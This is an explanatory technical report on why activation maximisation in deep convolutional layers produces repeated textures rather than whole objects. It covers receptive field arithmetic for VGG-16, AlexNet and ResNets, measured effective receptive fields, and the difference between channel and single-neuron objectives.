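# Why maximising activations in deep convolutional layers gives repeated textures instead of whole objects

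## What activation maximisation does and what deep layers show

Activation maximisation is a method for finding out what a part of an image-recognition network responds to. A program starts with a picture of random noise and changes the pixels a little at a time so that the chosen part responds more and more strongly. The final pattern is evidence of what that part detects. Researchers have used the method mostly on convolutional neural networks. For parts of these networks close to the input, the pictures show stripes, spots and grids. For deeper parts, they often show dog fur or the same eye repeated across the whole picture, rather than a whole dog.

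### Convolutional layers, channels and pooling

A photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer uses filters to turn these grids into new ones. A filter is a small block of weights, often 3 by 3 positions across and deep enough to cover every incoming grid. To compute one number in a new grid, the network multiplies each weight by the input number under it, adds up the products and a constant, and in most designs replaces a negative result with zero. It then moves the filter by a step (the stride) and computes the next number with the same weights, repeating this across the picture.

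Each of these numbers is the output of one unit, or neuron. All the units that apply the same filter at different positions make up a channel, or feature map. A channel is a grid that keeps the layout of the image, so a response in its top left corner comes from something in the top left of the image. The network in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) has 256 channels of 13 by 13 units in its fifth convolutional layer, which makes 43,264 units but only 256 filters. A filter's weights don't depend on position in the image, so when a pattern moves, the response to it moves too and otherwise stays much the same, at least away from the borders.

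The grids also shrink with depth. Much of the shrinking comes from pooling layers, which typically keep only the largest number in each small block of a channel. In VGG-19, which has sixteen convolutional layers and five pooling layers, a photograph 224 pixels wide has become a grid 14 units wide by the fifth group of layers, so one step along the grid corresponds to 16 pixels in the photograph. A 3 by 3 filter at that depth therefore depends, through the layers below it, on a much larger piece of the image than a 3 by 3 filter applied directly to pixels. A unit's receptive field is the region of the input that can affect that unit. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its size from the filter widths and strides of the layers below.

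After the last convolutional layer, older designs such as VGG have a few fully connected layers, which give every unit at every position its own weight. The final layer produces one score per class, called the class logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Nearly all the networks discussed here were trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in a thousand classes.

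### Gradient ascent on pixels

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and gave it its name. Before that, the obvious way to study a unit was to search a dataset for the images that excite it most. They pointed out that this leaves the researcher guessing which portion of each image matters and what the images have in common, and that there is no need to restrict the search to existing images anyway. They posed the matter as an optimisation problem:

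$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \;\text{s.t.}\; \lVert x\rVert = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

Here $x$ is the input picture, $\theta$ denotes the trained network's fixed weights, and $h_{ij}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$. The condition $\lVert x\rVert = \rho$ holds the overall size of the pixel values constant. Without it, a picture could often produce a higher activation just by having more extreme pixel values.

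There is no direct way to solve this for a deep network, so one climbs. Backpropagation, the procedure that also serves for training, gives the gradient: for every pixel, the rate at which the activation would rise if that pixel's value went up slightly. One moves all the pixels a small step in that direction, computes the gradient again for the new picture, and repeats. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the step as

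$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(\theta, x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $a$ is the activation to increase and $\epsilon$ the step size. Training does nearly the same thing with the roles exchanged, changing the weights and leaving the pictures alone.

The climb can end at a local peak, where no small change raises the activation, although a quite different picture might. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting pictures per unit and found, to their surprise, that most led to roughly the same pattern. But their networks had no convolutional layers, and their inputs were small, either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or patches of natural images of 12 by 12. With patches of 20 by 20, the runs no longer converged on one pattern. The researchers left convolutional networks and larger images to later work, so they did not examine repetition across a large image. They noted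 that the optimised pictures looked more like parts of images than like whole training examples, and thought this might describe more accurately what a unit does.

On photographs of normal size, plain gradient ascent mostly produces noise, with fine, meaningless patterns that the network still responds to strongly. Most later work therefore adds an image prior, a rule that pushes the canvas to look more like a natural image. The simplest prior is a penalty $R(x)$, and the program maximises $a(x) - R(x)$.

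The method is still used, now often on targets other than single filters. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations as features, only a few of which are active at once. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) does the same with images of 128 by 128 pixels, maximising a feature's average activation over all positions.

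### What to maximise

The choice between one position and all positions long predates that work. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists five objectives. In the table, $a[x,y,z]$ is the output of the unit at position $(x,y)$ in channel $z$ of some layer, and $s_k$ is the logit of class $k$.

| Objective | What the program makes larger | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | one unit at one position | $a[x,y,z]$ |
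| Channel | the average of one channel over all positions | $\text{mean}_{x,y}\; a[x,y,z]$ |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | the squared outputs of all units in a layer | $\sum_{x,y,z} a[x,y,z]^2$ |
| Class logit | the score for one class before softmax | $s_k$ |
| Class probability | the score for one class after softmax | $e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$ |

Olah and colleagues used the channel objective for most of their pictures. This is easy to miss because writers commonly describe a picture of a channel as showing "what a neuron responds to". The two objectives differ only slightly in code. The Keras tutorial *Visualizing what convnets learn* (2020) computes the mean of one filter's outputs over the grid, excluding two rows of units along each edge to avoid border artefacts. Replacing the mean with a single entry of the grid would give the neuron objective.

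Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) introduced the whole-layer objective in *Inceptionism*, usually starting from a photograph instead of noise. The objective squares each unit's activation, so a unit's influence on the pixels is proportional to how active it already is. This exaggerates whatever the layer has begun to detect, so a cloud that looks faintly like a bird, for example, turns into a bird.

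The last two rows of the table are not interchangeable. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that a class can have a high probability because its own score is large or because all the other scores are small. An image can therefore get a probability near 1 for "magpie" while containing little evidence of a magpie.

### What appears at each depth

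The fullest public record is for GoogLeNet, a classifier that *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2015) introduced under the codename Inception. Nine blocks, labelled 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b, make up most of its depth, and the appendix to *Feature Visualization* has pictures for the channels in each block.

Block 3a gives textures, each a small pattern tiled over the canvas. In 3b the textures are more complicated but still very local. The images become much more complex in block 4a, which follows a pooling step, and show bookshelves, rivets and dog eyes. In 4b one channel responds to billiard balls and another to trees with sky above and ground below. Block 4c has palm trees, wheels, houses and dogs on leashes. Block 4d has dog snouts, snake heads and plates of restaurant food, along with some channels that respond to several unrelated things. Block 4e still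 has texture channels, including ones for turtle shell, cat fur, bread and cauliflower. In 5a the subjects remain specific (candles, brass instruments, traffic lights), but the images are harder to read, and the appendix describes those for 5b as "mostly nonsensical collages".

The pictures are clearest around layer 4c, where parts and some whole objects are easy to recognise, and become harder to recognise in later layers. Because the progression from texture to object is not steady, someone who has looked at only one deep layer of one network can easily infer the wrong rule.

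The pictures from VGG-16, a plainer network with its convolutional layers in five groups, look more uniform. Chollet (2016), in *How convolutional neural networks see the world*, ran the channel objective on its filters. The first layers gave colours and directions, the next gave grids and spots, and the last group gave textures resembling feathers, eyes and other material from the training objects. Chollet then maximised the network's output for two classes. The sea snake picture did not look like a sea snake, though the network classified it as one with 99.9% confidence. The magpie picture resembled a magpie only in its local texture, with feathers and perhaps a beak or two.

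The magpie picture should be treated with caution as evidence, because Chollet maximised the class probability instead of the logit, which is the weaker choice for the reason just given. The code shown for the filter pictures also has no image prior beyond starting from noisy grey and taking few steps. Chollet has since marked the post as very outdated. Better priors improve class pictures considerably. Yosinski and colleagues reported that a viewer can nearly always guess the class from a set of their optimised pictures, and some of their beetles have structure spanning more than 100 pixels on a canvas 227 pixels wide.

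A different technique also supports the texture reading. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Every Filter Extracts A Specific Texture In Convolutional Neural Networks*, recorded a photograph's activations in a layer of VGG-19. At each position they put the sum of all channels into one chosen channel and set the others to zero, then optimised an image to reproduce the edited activations. Each filter produced its own texture, which was the same whether they started from a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge or of a German riverfront. Textures from higher layers had more colours and more intricate structure. This establishes that filters have distinct and stable preferences, but it is weaker evidence that they prefer textures to objects, because the method requires the chosen filter to respond almost everywhere in the picture, which an isolated object could hardly achieve.

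Deep layers do sometimes show whole objects. GoogLeNet gave palm trees and houses, and the convolutional layers that Yosinski and colleagues examined gave recognisable wheels, faces and bottles. The examples they printed are hand-picked, but they also published images for every filter. One channel in their fifth layer responds to the faces of people, cats and lions, even though ImageNet has no class for faces. Mordvintsev and colleagues also found that whole objects tend to emerge from the higher layers under the DeepDream objective.

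### The common explanation and its difficulty

The usual explanation for the repetition is that each unit in a convolutional layer depends on only a patch of the image, and the same filter operates at every position. The patch that most excites the filter at one position will also do so at every other, so an image that excites the whole channel will repeat that patch. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* gives this explanation for block 3a, where the receptive fields are small, and it is largely sound for that block. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly notes that an early neuron's receptive field is usually smaller than the input image.

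Small receptive fields don't explain the textures in deep layers. Chollet's feathers and eyes came from the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, which was trained on images 224 pixels wide. In the very last of these layers, the receptive field is 196 pixels wide, large enough to contain an entire bird. Deeper networks have receptive fields larger than the image itself.

Repetition also appears in pictures made by maximising class logits, where it is harder to explain. In networks like these, a logit takes in the whole picture through the fully connected layers and has no neighbouring copies that apply the same weights elsewhere, so neither the small patch nor the shared filter can explain the repetition. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, listed it among the method's standing faults, giving the example of several ostrich heads with no bodies. In their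 2019 survey, the same three researchers described bell-pepper pictures with segments of pepper scattered about instead of one whole pepper, and asked whether the network had ever learned the shape of a whole pepper or only its shiny green skin. Better optimisation has not removed the effect. Zhu and Cangelosi used a modern frequency-based method with a thousand steps per picture and still got clusters of ladybirds and butterflies from the class logits of MobileNet, a small convolutional network. Under the same procedure, ResNet50V2, which is about six times larger, gave more coherent forms in its intermediate layers, so the network itself makes some difference.

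Another problem for this account is that a filter can be excited at every position without producing a repeating pattern. Zipser (2015), in *Node Specificity in Convolutional Deep Nets Depends on Receptive Field Position*, trained the GoogLeNet design on 869 ImageNet categories of people and clothing, then optimised images to excite one filter at all positions at once. A filter from a low layer gave a repeating pattern, as expected. One from a deeper layer gave an older man in the centre, with small rows of people in the background to the left and a partly hidden figure to the right. Another, deeper still, gave structured scenes with one or two clear faces in each. Photographs of people tend to have similar layouts, and a network trained on little else may be unusually good at producing them, so a network trained on all thousand ImageNet classes may not give the same result.

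## Working out how much of the image a unit sees

One can test the small-patch explanation by comparing the width of a unit's receptive field with the width of the canvas, the image that the program optimises. The narrower the field, the more copies of a motif, the small pattern that recurs, can fit on the canvas. One can calculate the field's width by hand, without running the network or knowing its weights.

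### The recursion for size and step

For layer $l$, let $k_l$ be the filter width and $s_l$ the stride. Let $r_l$ be the width in pixels of one unit's receptive field, and $j_l$ the step, meaning the distance in pixels between the fields of two neighbouring units. A pixel depends only on itself, so $r_0 = 1$ and $j_0 = 1$. After that

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\,s_l .$$

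A filter of width $k$ covers $k$ neighbouring units in the layer below. The first of these depends on $r_{l-1}$ pixels. Each of the other $k-1$ units adds only $j_{l-1}$ new pixels, because its field starts $j_{l-1}$ pixels after the previous one and mostly overlaps it. Moving one place along the new grid means moving $s_l$ places along the old one, so the step is multiplied by $s_l$. Pooling layers are counted in the same way as other filters.

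*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) applies the recursion in this form to Impala, a small network for reinforcement learning. The first filter is 3 wide and gives a field of 3 pixels. A pooling layer of width 3 and stride 2 then widens the field to 5 pixels and doubles the step. The next two filters are also 3 wide, and they widen the field to 9 and then 13 pixels. Because the step has doubled, each of them adds four pixels, while the first filter added two.

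One can also write the whole sum at once, as *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* does:

$$r_L = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

Each layer widens the receptive field by its filter width $k$ minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers. Operations that work on one position at a time, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, have $k = 1$ and add nothing. A layer's stride affects only the fields of later layers. In a network with parallel paths, such as GoogLeNet, the field is the largest that any path gives.

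### VGG-16, AlexNet and the ResNets

In VGG-16 every convolutional filter is 3 wide with stride 1, and every pooling layer is 2 wide with stride 2.

| Layer | Filter width $k$ | Stride $s$ | Field $r$ (pixels) | Step $j$ (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| conv1_2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| pool1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| conv2_1 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| conv2_2 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| pool2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
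| conv3_1 | 3 | 1 | 24 | 4 |
| conv3_2 | 3 | 1 | 32 | 4 |
| conv3_3 | 3 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| pool3 | 2 | 2 | 44 | 8 |
| conv4_1 | 3 | 1 | 60 | 8 |
| conv4_2 | 3 | 1 | 76 | 8 |
| conv4_3 | 3 | 1 | 92 | 8 |
| pool4 | 2 | 2 | 100 | 16 |
| conv5_1 | 3 | 1 | 132 | 16 |
| conv5_2 | 3 | 1 | 164 | 16 |
| conv5_3 | 3 | 1 | 196 | 16 |
| pool5 | 2 | 2 | 212 | 32 |

The receptive field grows mostly in the later layers. A filter in the fifth group adds 32 pixels to the field, while a filter of the same size in the first group adds 2. The published value for VGG-16 is often 212 pixels, which includes the last pooling layer.

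AlexNet, the 2012 network that made convolutional networks popular, has few layers, and its first two convolutional layers have wide filters (11 and 5 pixels). A unit's receptive field is 99 pixels wide in the third convolutional layer, 131 in the fourth, 163 in the fifth and 195 after the final pooling, where neighbouring units' fields are 32 pixels apart.

Published values for ResNet-50 disagree. *Computing Receptive Fields* gives 483 pixels for a TensorFlow version, while Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, give 427 for the version in torchvision, a widely used library of models. Both are right, because the TensorFlow code halves the grid one block earlier at three points. Three filters therefore work at twice the step and add 8, 16 and 32 pixels, which accounts for the difference of 56. Anyone calculating this for their own network will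 need the strides from the code they run.

The number of layers is also a poor guide to the size of the field. ResNet-34 has a field of 899 pixels, twice that of ResNet-50, because each of its blocks has two filters of width 3. A ResNet-50 block has only one, between two filters of width 1 that don't widen the field. Fields this wide extend beyond the photograph, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also mentions as a possibility. The part outside contains padding, the zeros that a layer adds around its grid.

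In GoogLeNet, the receptive field measured through the widest filter in each block is 59 pixels wide in block 3a, 171 in 4a, 299 in 4c and 427 in 4e. The block 4e units that produce turtle shell and cat fur therefore have fields nearly twice as wide as a training photograph.

### How many copies should fit

If the small-patch explanation is correct and the motif fills the receptive field, the number of copies that fit on the canvas without overlapping is roughly the canvas area divided by the field area. For a canvas 224 pixels wide, this is $(224/40)^2 \approx 31$ at conv3_3 of VGG-16, $(224/92)^2 \approx 6$ at conv4_3, and $(224/196)^2 \approx 1.3$ at conv5_3. For the last layer of ResNet-50, it is less than one.

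These counts include only fields that don't overlap, so they are far smaller than the number of units. At conv3_3 the canvas has 56 by 56 positions, and neighbouring fields share 36 of their 40 columns. The separate fields matter because no single unit there depends on two points 40 pixels apart. Nothing in the objective directly links patterns that far apart, so the best local pattern can repeat across the canvas without lowering the objective.

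The field also sets only an upper limit on the size of the motif. A unit with a 92-pixel field may respond to an eye 30 pixels across and hardly at all to its surroundings. The counts are therefore better read as minimums.

The simple argument works well for the middle layers. It predicts dozens of copies at conv3_3 and a handful at conv4_3, and it explains why the repeated motif should be part of an object. The main object in an ImageNet photograph usually takes up much of the frame, so during training a unit with a field of 40 or 92 pixels mostly receives pieces of animals. The argument fails at conv5_3, where a whole bird fits in the field and the image has room for only one copy.

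That conclusion is slightly weaker at the edges of the canvas. *Computing Receptive Fields* also gives formulas for where each field lies. For conv5_3 on a canvas of 224 pixels, the unit in column $u$ (counting from 0 to 13) has a field that runs from pixel $16u - 90$ to pixel $16u + 105$. Only columns 6 and 7 have fields that fit inside the canvas, and the same is true of rows, so only 4 of the 196 units have a complete field. A unit in a corner depends on a piece of canvas 106 pixels square, and padding makes up the rest of its field. The four corner pieces don't overlap, so in this limited sense there is room for four different patterns, although each corner unit gets only about a quarter of its usual input.

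### Why the outer pixels of a field count for little

A larger correction is needed because pixels within the receptive field don't all influence the unit equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured this influence in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* by taking the derivative of the unit's output with respect to each pixel, which gradient ascent also uses. The effective receptive field is the region where this influence is more than negligible, and they found that it covers a fraction of the full field.

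When activation maximisation targets a single unit, each step changes every pixel in proportion to its influence on that unit. Pixels near the middle of the receptive field have more influence, so they change faster than those in the outer parts, and a short run may leave the outer parts close to the starting noise.

The derivative falls off towards the edge of the field because pixels there have fewer routes to the unit. Along one dimension, a unit at the top of two layers with filters 3 wide has a field of 5 pixels, which have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes to the unit. If all weights equal one and there are no other operations between the layers, the derivative with respect to each pixel equals its number of routes. With twenty such layers, the field is 41 pixels wide, and the central pixel has 377,379,369 routes to the unit, compared with one for a pixel at the edge.

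To get the general shape, think of a route as a sum of $n$ random offsets, one per layer, each equally likely to be any of $0, 1, \dots, k-1$. By the central limit theorem the distribution of such a sum approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, as $n$ grows. Its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2 - 1)}{12}} .$$

For twenty filters of width 3, this gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{160/12} \approx 3.7$ pixels. About 95% of the influence along a line falls within a span of four standard deviations, which is 14.6 pixels, or 36% of the field's width. In two dimensions, a square of that width covers about 13% of the field's area. Adding layers reduces these percentages, because the width of the full field grows in proportion to $n$ and that of the Gaussian only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. With forty layers, the field is 81 pixels wide and four standard deviations cover about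 a quarter of that width.

Weights in real networks don't all equal one, so Luo and colleagues extended the result to random weights, where the average influence is zero but its variance has the same Gaussian shape. They then extended it to networks that replace negative values with zero, by assuming that the gradients are independent of the weights. They left a full treatment of negative weights for later. In their tests on networks with random weights, the effective field grew as the 0.56th power of the number of layers, close to the predicted square root.

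The formula is for stride 1. With strides, each layer's offset counts for as many pixels as the step below it, so the variances add up as

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_l j_{l-1}^2\,\frac{k_l^2 - 1}{12} .$$

If we treat pooling as a plain average, this makes four standard deviations equal to about 25 pixels for conv3_3 of VGG-16, 52 for conv4_3 and 106 for conv5_3.

### Measured widths in trained networks

Two groups have measured how much of the image a unit sees by covering up parts of photographs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, took the images that activated each unit of an AlexNet-type network most strongly. They moved a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels across each image in steps of 3 pixels, which made about 5,000 altered copies per image. Where the patch caused a large change in the unit's activation, that part of the image mattered. They centred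 the resulting maps on the unit's position and averaged them.

In *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) adapted the method to the VGG-16 layers inside SSD, an object detector. They measured the area where the change was at least as large as the map's average, and used the square root of that area as the width.

| Layer | Full field | Copies on 224 pixels | Four standard deviations, from the formula | Measured width | Copies at measured width |
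|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 conv3_3 | 40 | 31 | 25 | 25.4 | 78 |
| VGG-16 conv4_3 | 92 | 6 | 52 | 54.1 | 17 |
| VGG-16 conv5_3 | 196 | 1.3 | 106 | 104.2 | 4.6 |
| AlexNet conv4 | 131 | 2.9 | 92 | 60.4 | 14 |
| AlexNet pool5 | 195 | 1.3 | 118 | 70.3 | 10 |

The close agreement for VGG-16 is partly luck, because the formula ignores the trained weights and Xiang and colleagues' cut-off has no particular connection with four standard deviations. For AlexNet, the formula gives widths far above the measured ones. But in both networks, the measured influential part of a deep unit's field is much smaller than the full field, about half as wide in VGG-16 and a little over a third as wide in AlexNet.

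The small-patch explanation therefore still holds in part. At conv5_3 the image has room for four or five motifs instead of one, and after the last pooling layer of AlexNet it has room for ten, so we should expect some repetition in the last layers of these two networks. The measured widths don't explain why the motif should be an eye or a patch of feathers, since a region 104 pixels wide has space for a small but complete bird. They also don't explain a picture with thirty copies at conv5_3. The motif in such a picture is much smaller than the region that influences the unit, so the repetition there must have another cause.

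ResNets are a harder case. Kim and colleagues took torchvision models trained on ImageNet and computed the gradient of the central position in the last grid, averaged over channels, for a test set of bird photographs. They kept only the positive values and fitted a Gaussian to them. For ResNet-50 the standard deviation was about 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically. Four standard deviations are roughly 250 pixels, which is wider than the canvas, so even by the narrower measure the last layer of ResNet-50 has no room for a second copy.

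The width also did not keep growing with depth, contrary to the square-root rule. ResNet-152 has a full field of 1,451 pixels, more than three times that of ResNet-50, yet its standard deviation was about 60. The same procedure gave about 97 for ResNet-34, so it can register larger values, and the size of the photographs (224 pixels) is probably not what limited the result. A likelier reason is the skip connection, a shortcut in each ResNet block that adds the block's input to its output. A route through a shortcut makes no sideways movement, and Luo and colleagues' analysis shows that such connections narrow the effective field.

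Lee, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks*, measured the standard deviation at the end of each of ResNet-50's four stages, using 5,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. It grew by an average factor of 2.29 per stage. The full field of the torchvision version grows by an average factor of about 2.4 over the same stages, so the two widen at nearly the same rate, and striding seems to cause most of the widening. Dividing Kim and colleagues' 63 pixels by 2.29 gives about 28 for the third stage, or about 110 pixels at four standard deviations. That would leave room for about four copies on a 224-pixel canvas. This estimate is rough because it combines two datasets and assumes that the average factor applies to the last stage.

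### What training and architecture change

Training changes the field's effective size but not its full size. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label every pixel in street scenes from the CamVid dataset. The units in its top convolutional layer had a full field 505 pixels across. Their effective field was about 100 pixels across with random weights and almost 150 after training. They also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, where the images are 32 pixels across and the full field was 74. The effective field again grew considerably, but still didn't fill the image.

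Further training can also shrink the effective field. When Kim and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 further on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 classes, the standard deviation fell from about 63 pixels to 58. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025), which uses convolutional networks to simulate how materials change over time, proposes that training adapts the effective field to the distances over which the data are correlated. If that is right, a network trained on close-up textures should have narrower effective fields than the same design trained on whole scenes, and the widths in the table above may not apply to it.

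Striding is the easiest design change for widening the effective field. When Luo and colleagues gave three layers in a plain fifteen-layer convolutional network a stride of 2, the field grew markedly. Spacing out the filter's weights (dilation) had the same effect. Designers still treat the narrow field as a fault worth correcting. *UniConvNet* (2025), for example, presents a convolutional network built to widen the effective field while keeping its Gaussian shape.

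Comparisons from 2026 are mostly pictures without widths, so they can't be used to work out how many copies of a pattern fit in the area a unit sees. *VisionHOPE* (2026) maps how strongly pixels influence the central positions of several networks, averaged over 50,000 photographs at 512 by 512 pixels. The map for ResNet-50 is a localised patch, while the map for Vim-S, which processes the image as a sequence, is strongly directional. *Vision Non-Causal Trapezoidal Mamba* (2026) makes similar maps before and after training and also finds that their form depends on the architecture. Both papers use the maps to argue for their own new designs, so the choice of comparisons may not be neutral.

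A transformer can connect every part of the image to every other within one layer, so the full field is the whole image from the first layer. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) found that the measured field widened from layer to layer after training, but hardly at all in untrained models. How much of the image a unit in these networks sees has to be measured, because it can't be calculated from filter widths.

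All these figures describe a typical unit, and individual channels can differ greatly from them. The AlexNet width of 70 pixels had a spread of about 22 pixels either way. Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influential region in AlexNet's third layer was typically a Gaussian blob in the middle of the field. But one channel in the second layer responded to bright spots left of centre and was suppressed by bright spots in the middle.

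Fu also describes a procedure that suits anyone who already has activation maximisation running. It takes the ten photograph patches that most excite the unit, runs gradient ascent on that single unit from each, and subtracts the original patch from the result. Averaging the size of the changes gives a map of where the optimisation altered the patches. If a motif in the channel picture is about as wide as the bright area in this map, the effective field is a plausible cause of the motif's size.

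### Two meanings of "effective receptive field"

Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, use "effective receptive field" differently from Luo and colleagues. They use it for the whole region of the image that can influence a unit, and call the patch in the previous layer the "receptive field". Their example network, which locates human joints, ends with an effective field of 400 pixels. This report would call that the full field, and the influential part is probably much smaller.

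*IDSD* (2026), on separating a signal into its components, still uses "effective receptive field" for a size computed from filter widths and strides alone. Zhou and colleagues write of "theoretical" and "empirical" sizes, and Fu of a "maximum" field. How a number was obtained is a more reliable guide to its meaning than its name. A value calculated from widths and strides is the full field, while one that required trained weights and a set of images is the effective field. An effective field should be given with a cut-off, because its Gaussian shape has no edge. The same ResNet-50 unit has an effective field 127 pixels wide if one counts two standard deviations and about 250 if one counts four.

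### What a larger canvas should do

A program that maximises a convolutional channel can use a canvas wider or narrower than 224 pixels, as long as pooling doesn't shrink the grid to nothing, because a convolutional filter works on a grid of any size. Only fully connected layers fix the size, because they have separate weights for each position. In the original VGG-16, this affects the class logits but none of the convolutional channels. ResNet and GoogLeNet average each channel over the whole grid before their final layer, so their class logits can also be computed for other canvas sizes.

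A larger canvas should therefore hold more copies of a motif whose width in pixels stays the same. Doubling the canvas width to 448 pixels should raise the minimum count at conv4_3 from 6 to about 24. The reasoning is strong for units away from the border. Such a unit multiplies the same weights by the same pixels whatever lies outside its receptive field, so a given pattern excites it equally on a canvas of any size.

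The prediction is more interesting for deep layers, where the small canvas has room for only one copy. At conv5_3, the count should rise from 1.3 to about 5 if calculated from the full field, and from between 4 and 5 to about 18 if calculated from the measured width. For the last layer of ResNet-50, a canvas of 896 pixels should have room for about twelve copies of something that barely fits on one of 224 pixels. If a channel gives one coherent scene on the usual canvas, like the scenes with people that Zipser obtained, the scene should begin to repeat on a canvas several times as wide.

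Published pictures don't quite test this. Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, optimised images for both the central unit and the whole channel at three depths of ResNet-34, with fields of 11, 27 and 59 pixels. The channel images used a 224-pixel canvas, so their expected minimum counts are about 415, 69 and 14. Because the layer changed while the canvas stayed the same, any difference in repetition could equally come from what the layers respond to. MathWorks' software tutorial, *Visualize Features of a Convolutional Neural Network*, has the same limitation. It shows GoogLeNet channels at increasing depth and connects the larger features of later layers with their larger fields, but it doesn't try one channel at several canvas sizes.

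The missing experiment is cheap. Choose one channel, optimise it at 224, 448 and 896 pixels, and measure the distance between neighbouring copies in pixels. A distance that stays constant would support the prediction, and one that grows with the canvas would count against it. Three details could spoil the comparison:

- On a canvas twice as wide the channel objective averages over four times as many positions, while each pixel still influences the same number of units, so the gradient at each pixel is a quarter as large. Without a larger step size or a rescaled gradient, the large canvas will simply be less finished.
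- Border effects shrink as the canvas grows. At conv5_3 only 2% of the units have a complete field on a canvas of 224 pixels, against 33% on one of 448. Copies near the edge should be left out of the measurement.
- The starting image and the image prior must have the same statistics per pixel. Noise that the program stretches to fit the canvas brings in larger blobs, which could produce a larger motif by themselves. Enlarging the image partway through the optimisation would have a similar effect.

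If a page shows the 448-pixel picture at the same printed size as the 224-pixel one, its motifs look half as wide, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the unit prefers something smaller. Measuring the motifs in pixels avoids this mistake. It also lets a reader compare a picture found online with the table for VGG-16, provided the picture's maker gives the size of the original canvas.

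## Choosing between one neuron and a whole channel

Some pictures from the last convolutional layers of VGG-16 have a motif far smaller than the region that influences a unit, so receptive fields don't explain the motif's size. The choice of objective is part of the explanation. Most published pictures maximise a channel's average activation over all positions, and every extra copy of a pattern that excites the filter raises that average.

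### Why averaging over positions produces copies

Let $x$ be the canvas and $x_p$ the patch of it inside the receptive field at position $p$. A unit's output is some function $f$ of its patch, where $f$ includes every layer from the pixels up to that unit. All units in a channel have the same weights, so $f$ is the same at all $P$ positions, apart from those whose fields extend over the border. The channel objective is therefore

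$$C(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} f(x_p).$$

Suppose a patch gives a response of 10, a blank canvas gives 0, and the channel has 196 positions. One copy of the patch adds at least 10/196, or about 0.05, to the average. A second copy adds the same amount if it is far enough away that no unit's receptive field covers both. So does each later copy spaced this way, so the average keeps rising until the canvas is full.

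The gradient shows how the copies form:

$$\nabla C(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} S_p\,\nabla f(x_p).$$

Here $\nabla f(x_p)$ is the patch of pixel changes that raises the response at position $p$ fastest. The operator $S_p$ puts that patch at its position on the canvas and sets everything else to zero. Each ascent step is therefore a sum of shifted patches, one per position. The step strengthens any slight resemblance between the starting noise and the pattern that activates the filter most, everywhere on the canvas at once.

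The motifs look alike because the optimisation maximises the same function at every position. If that function has several peaks, it can reach different ones at different positions. *Feature Visualization* shows a channel in GoogLeNet's block 4e that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and a single picture of such a channel could mix them.

The shifted patches overlap heavily. In VGG-16, a pixel that isn't near the border lies in the receptive fields of 100 units at conv3_3. At conv5_3, the central pixel of a 224-pixel canvas lies in the receptive fields of 144 of the 196 units. The change to each pixel is a compromise between all the units that cover it, so the result may not be a set of separate copies. The scenes with people that Zipser obtained from deep filters are presumably such compromises, where one layout activates the filter reasonably well at many positions.

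The neuron objective keeps only one term of the sum, $f(x_q)$ at a chosen position $q$. Its gradient is zero outside that neuron's receptive field. For a central neuron on a 224×224-pixel canvas, the field covers 3% of the pixels at conv3_3, 17% at conv4_3 and 77% at conv5_3. The other pixels keep their starting values unless an image prior alters them.

*Native Objectives*, a documentation page for the visualisation library Lucent, also says that the channel objective should produce a repeated feature and the neuron objective a single instance of it. The page presents this as an expectation and has no pictures to support it.

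The web article *Feature Visualization I* describes an experiment that goes from one neuron to a whole channel. It uses InceptionV3, a deeper successor to GoogLeNet, and a channel with a 17 by 17 grid of neurons. The program maximised the first neuron alone, then the first two, and so on in reading order until the objective included all 289. Maximising a single neuron visibly changed only a small area of the image, matching the neuron's position in the grid. As the program added neurons, the pattern spread across the image.

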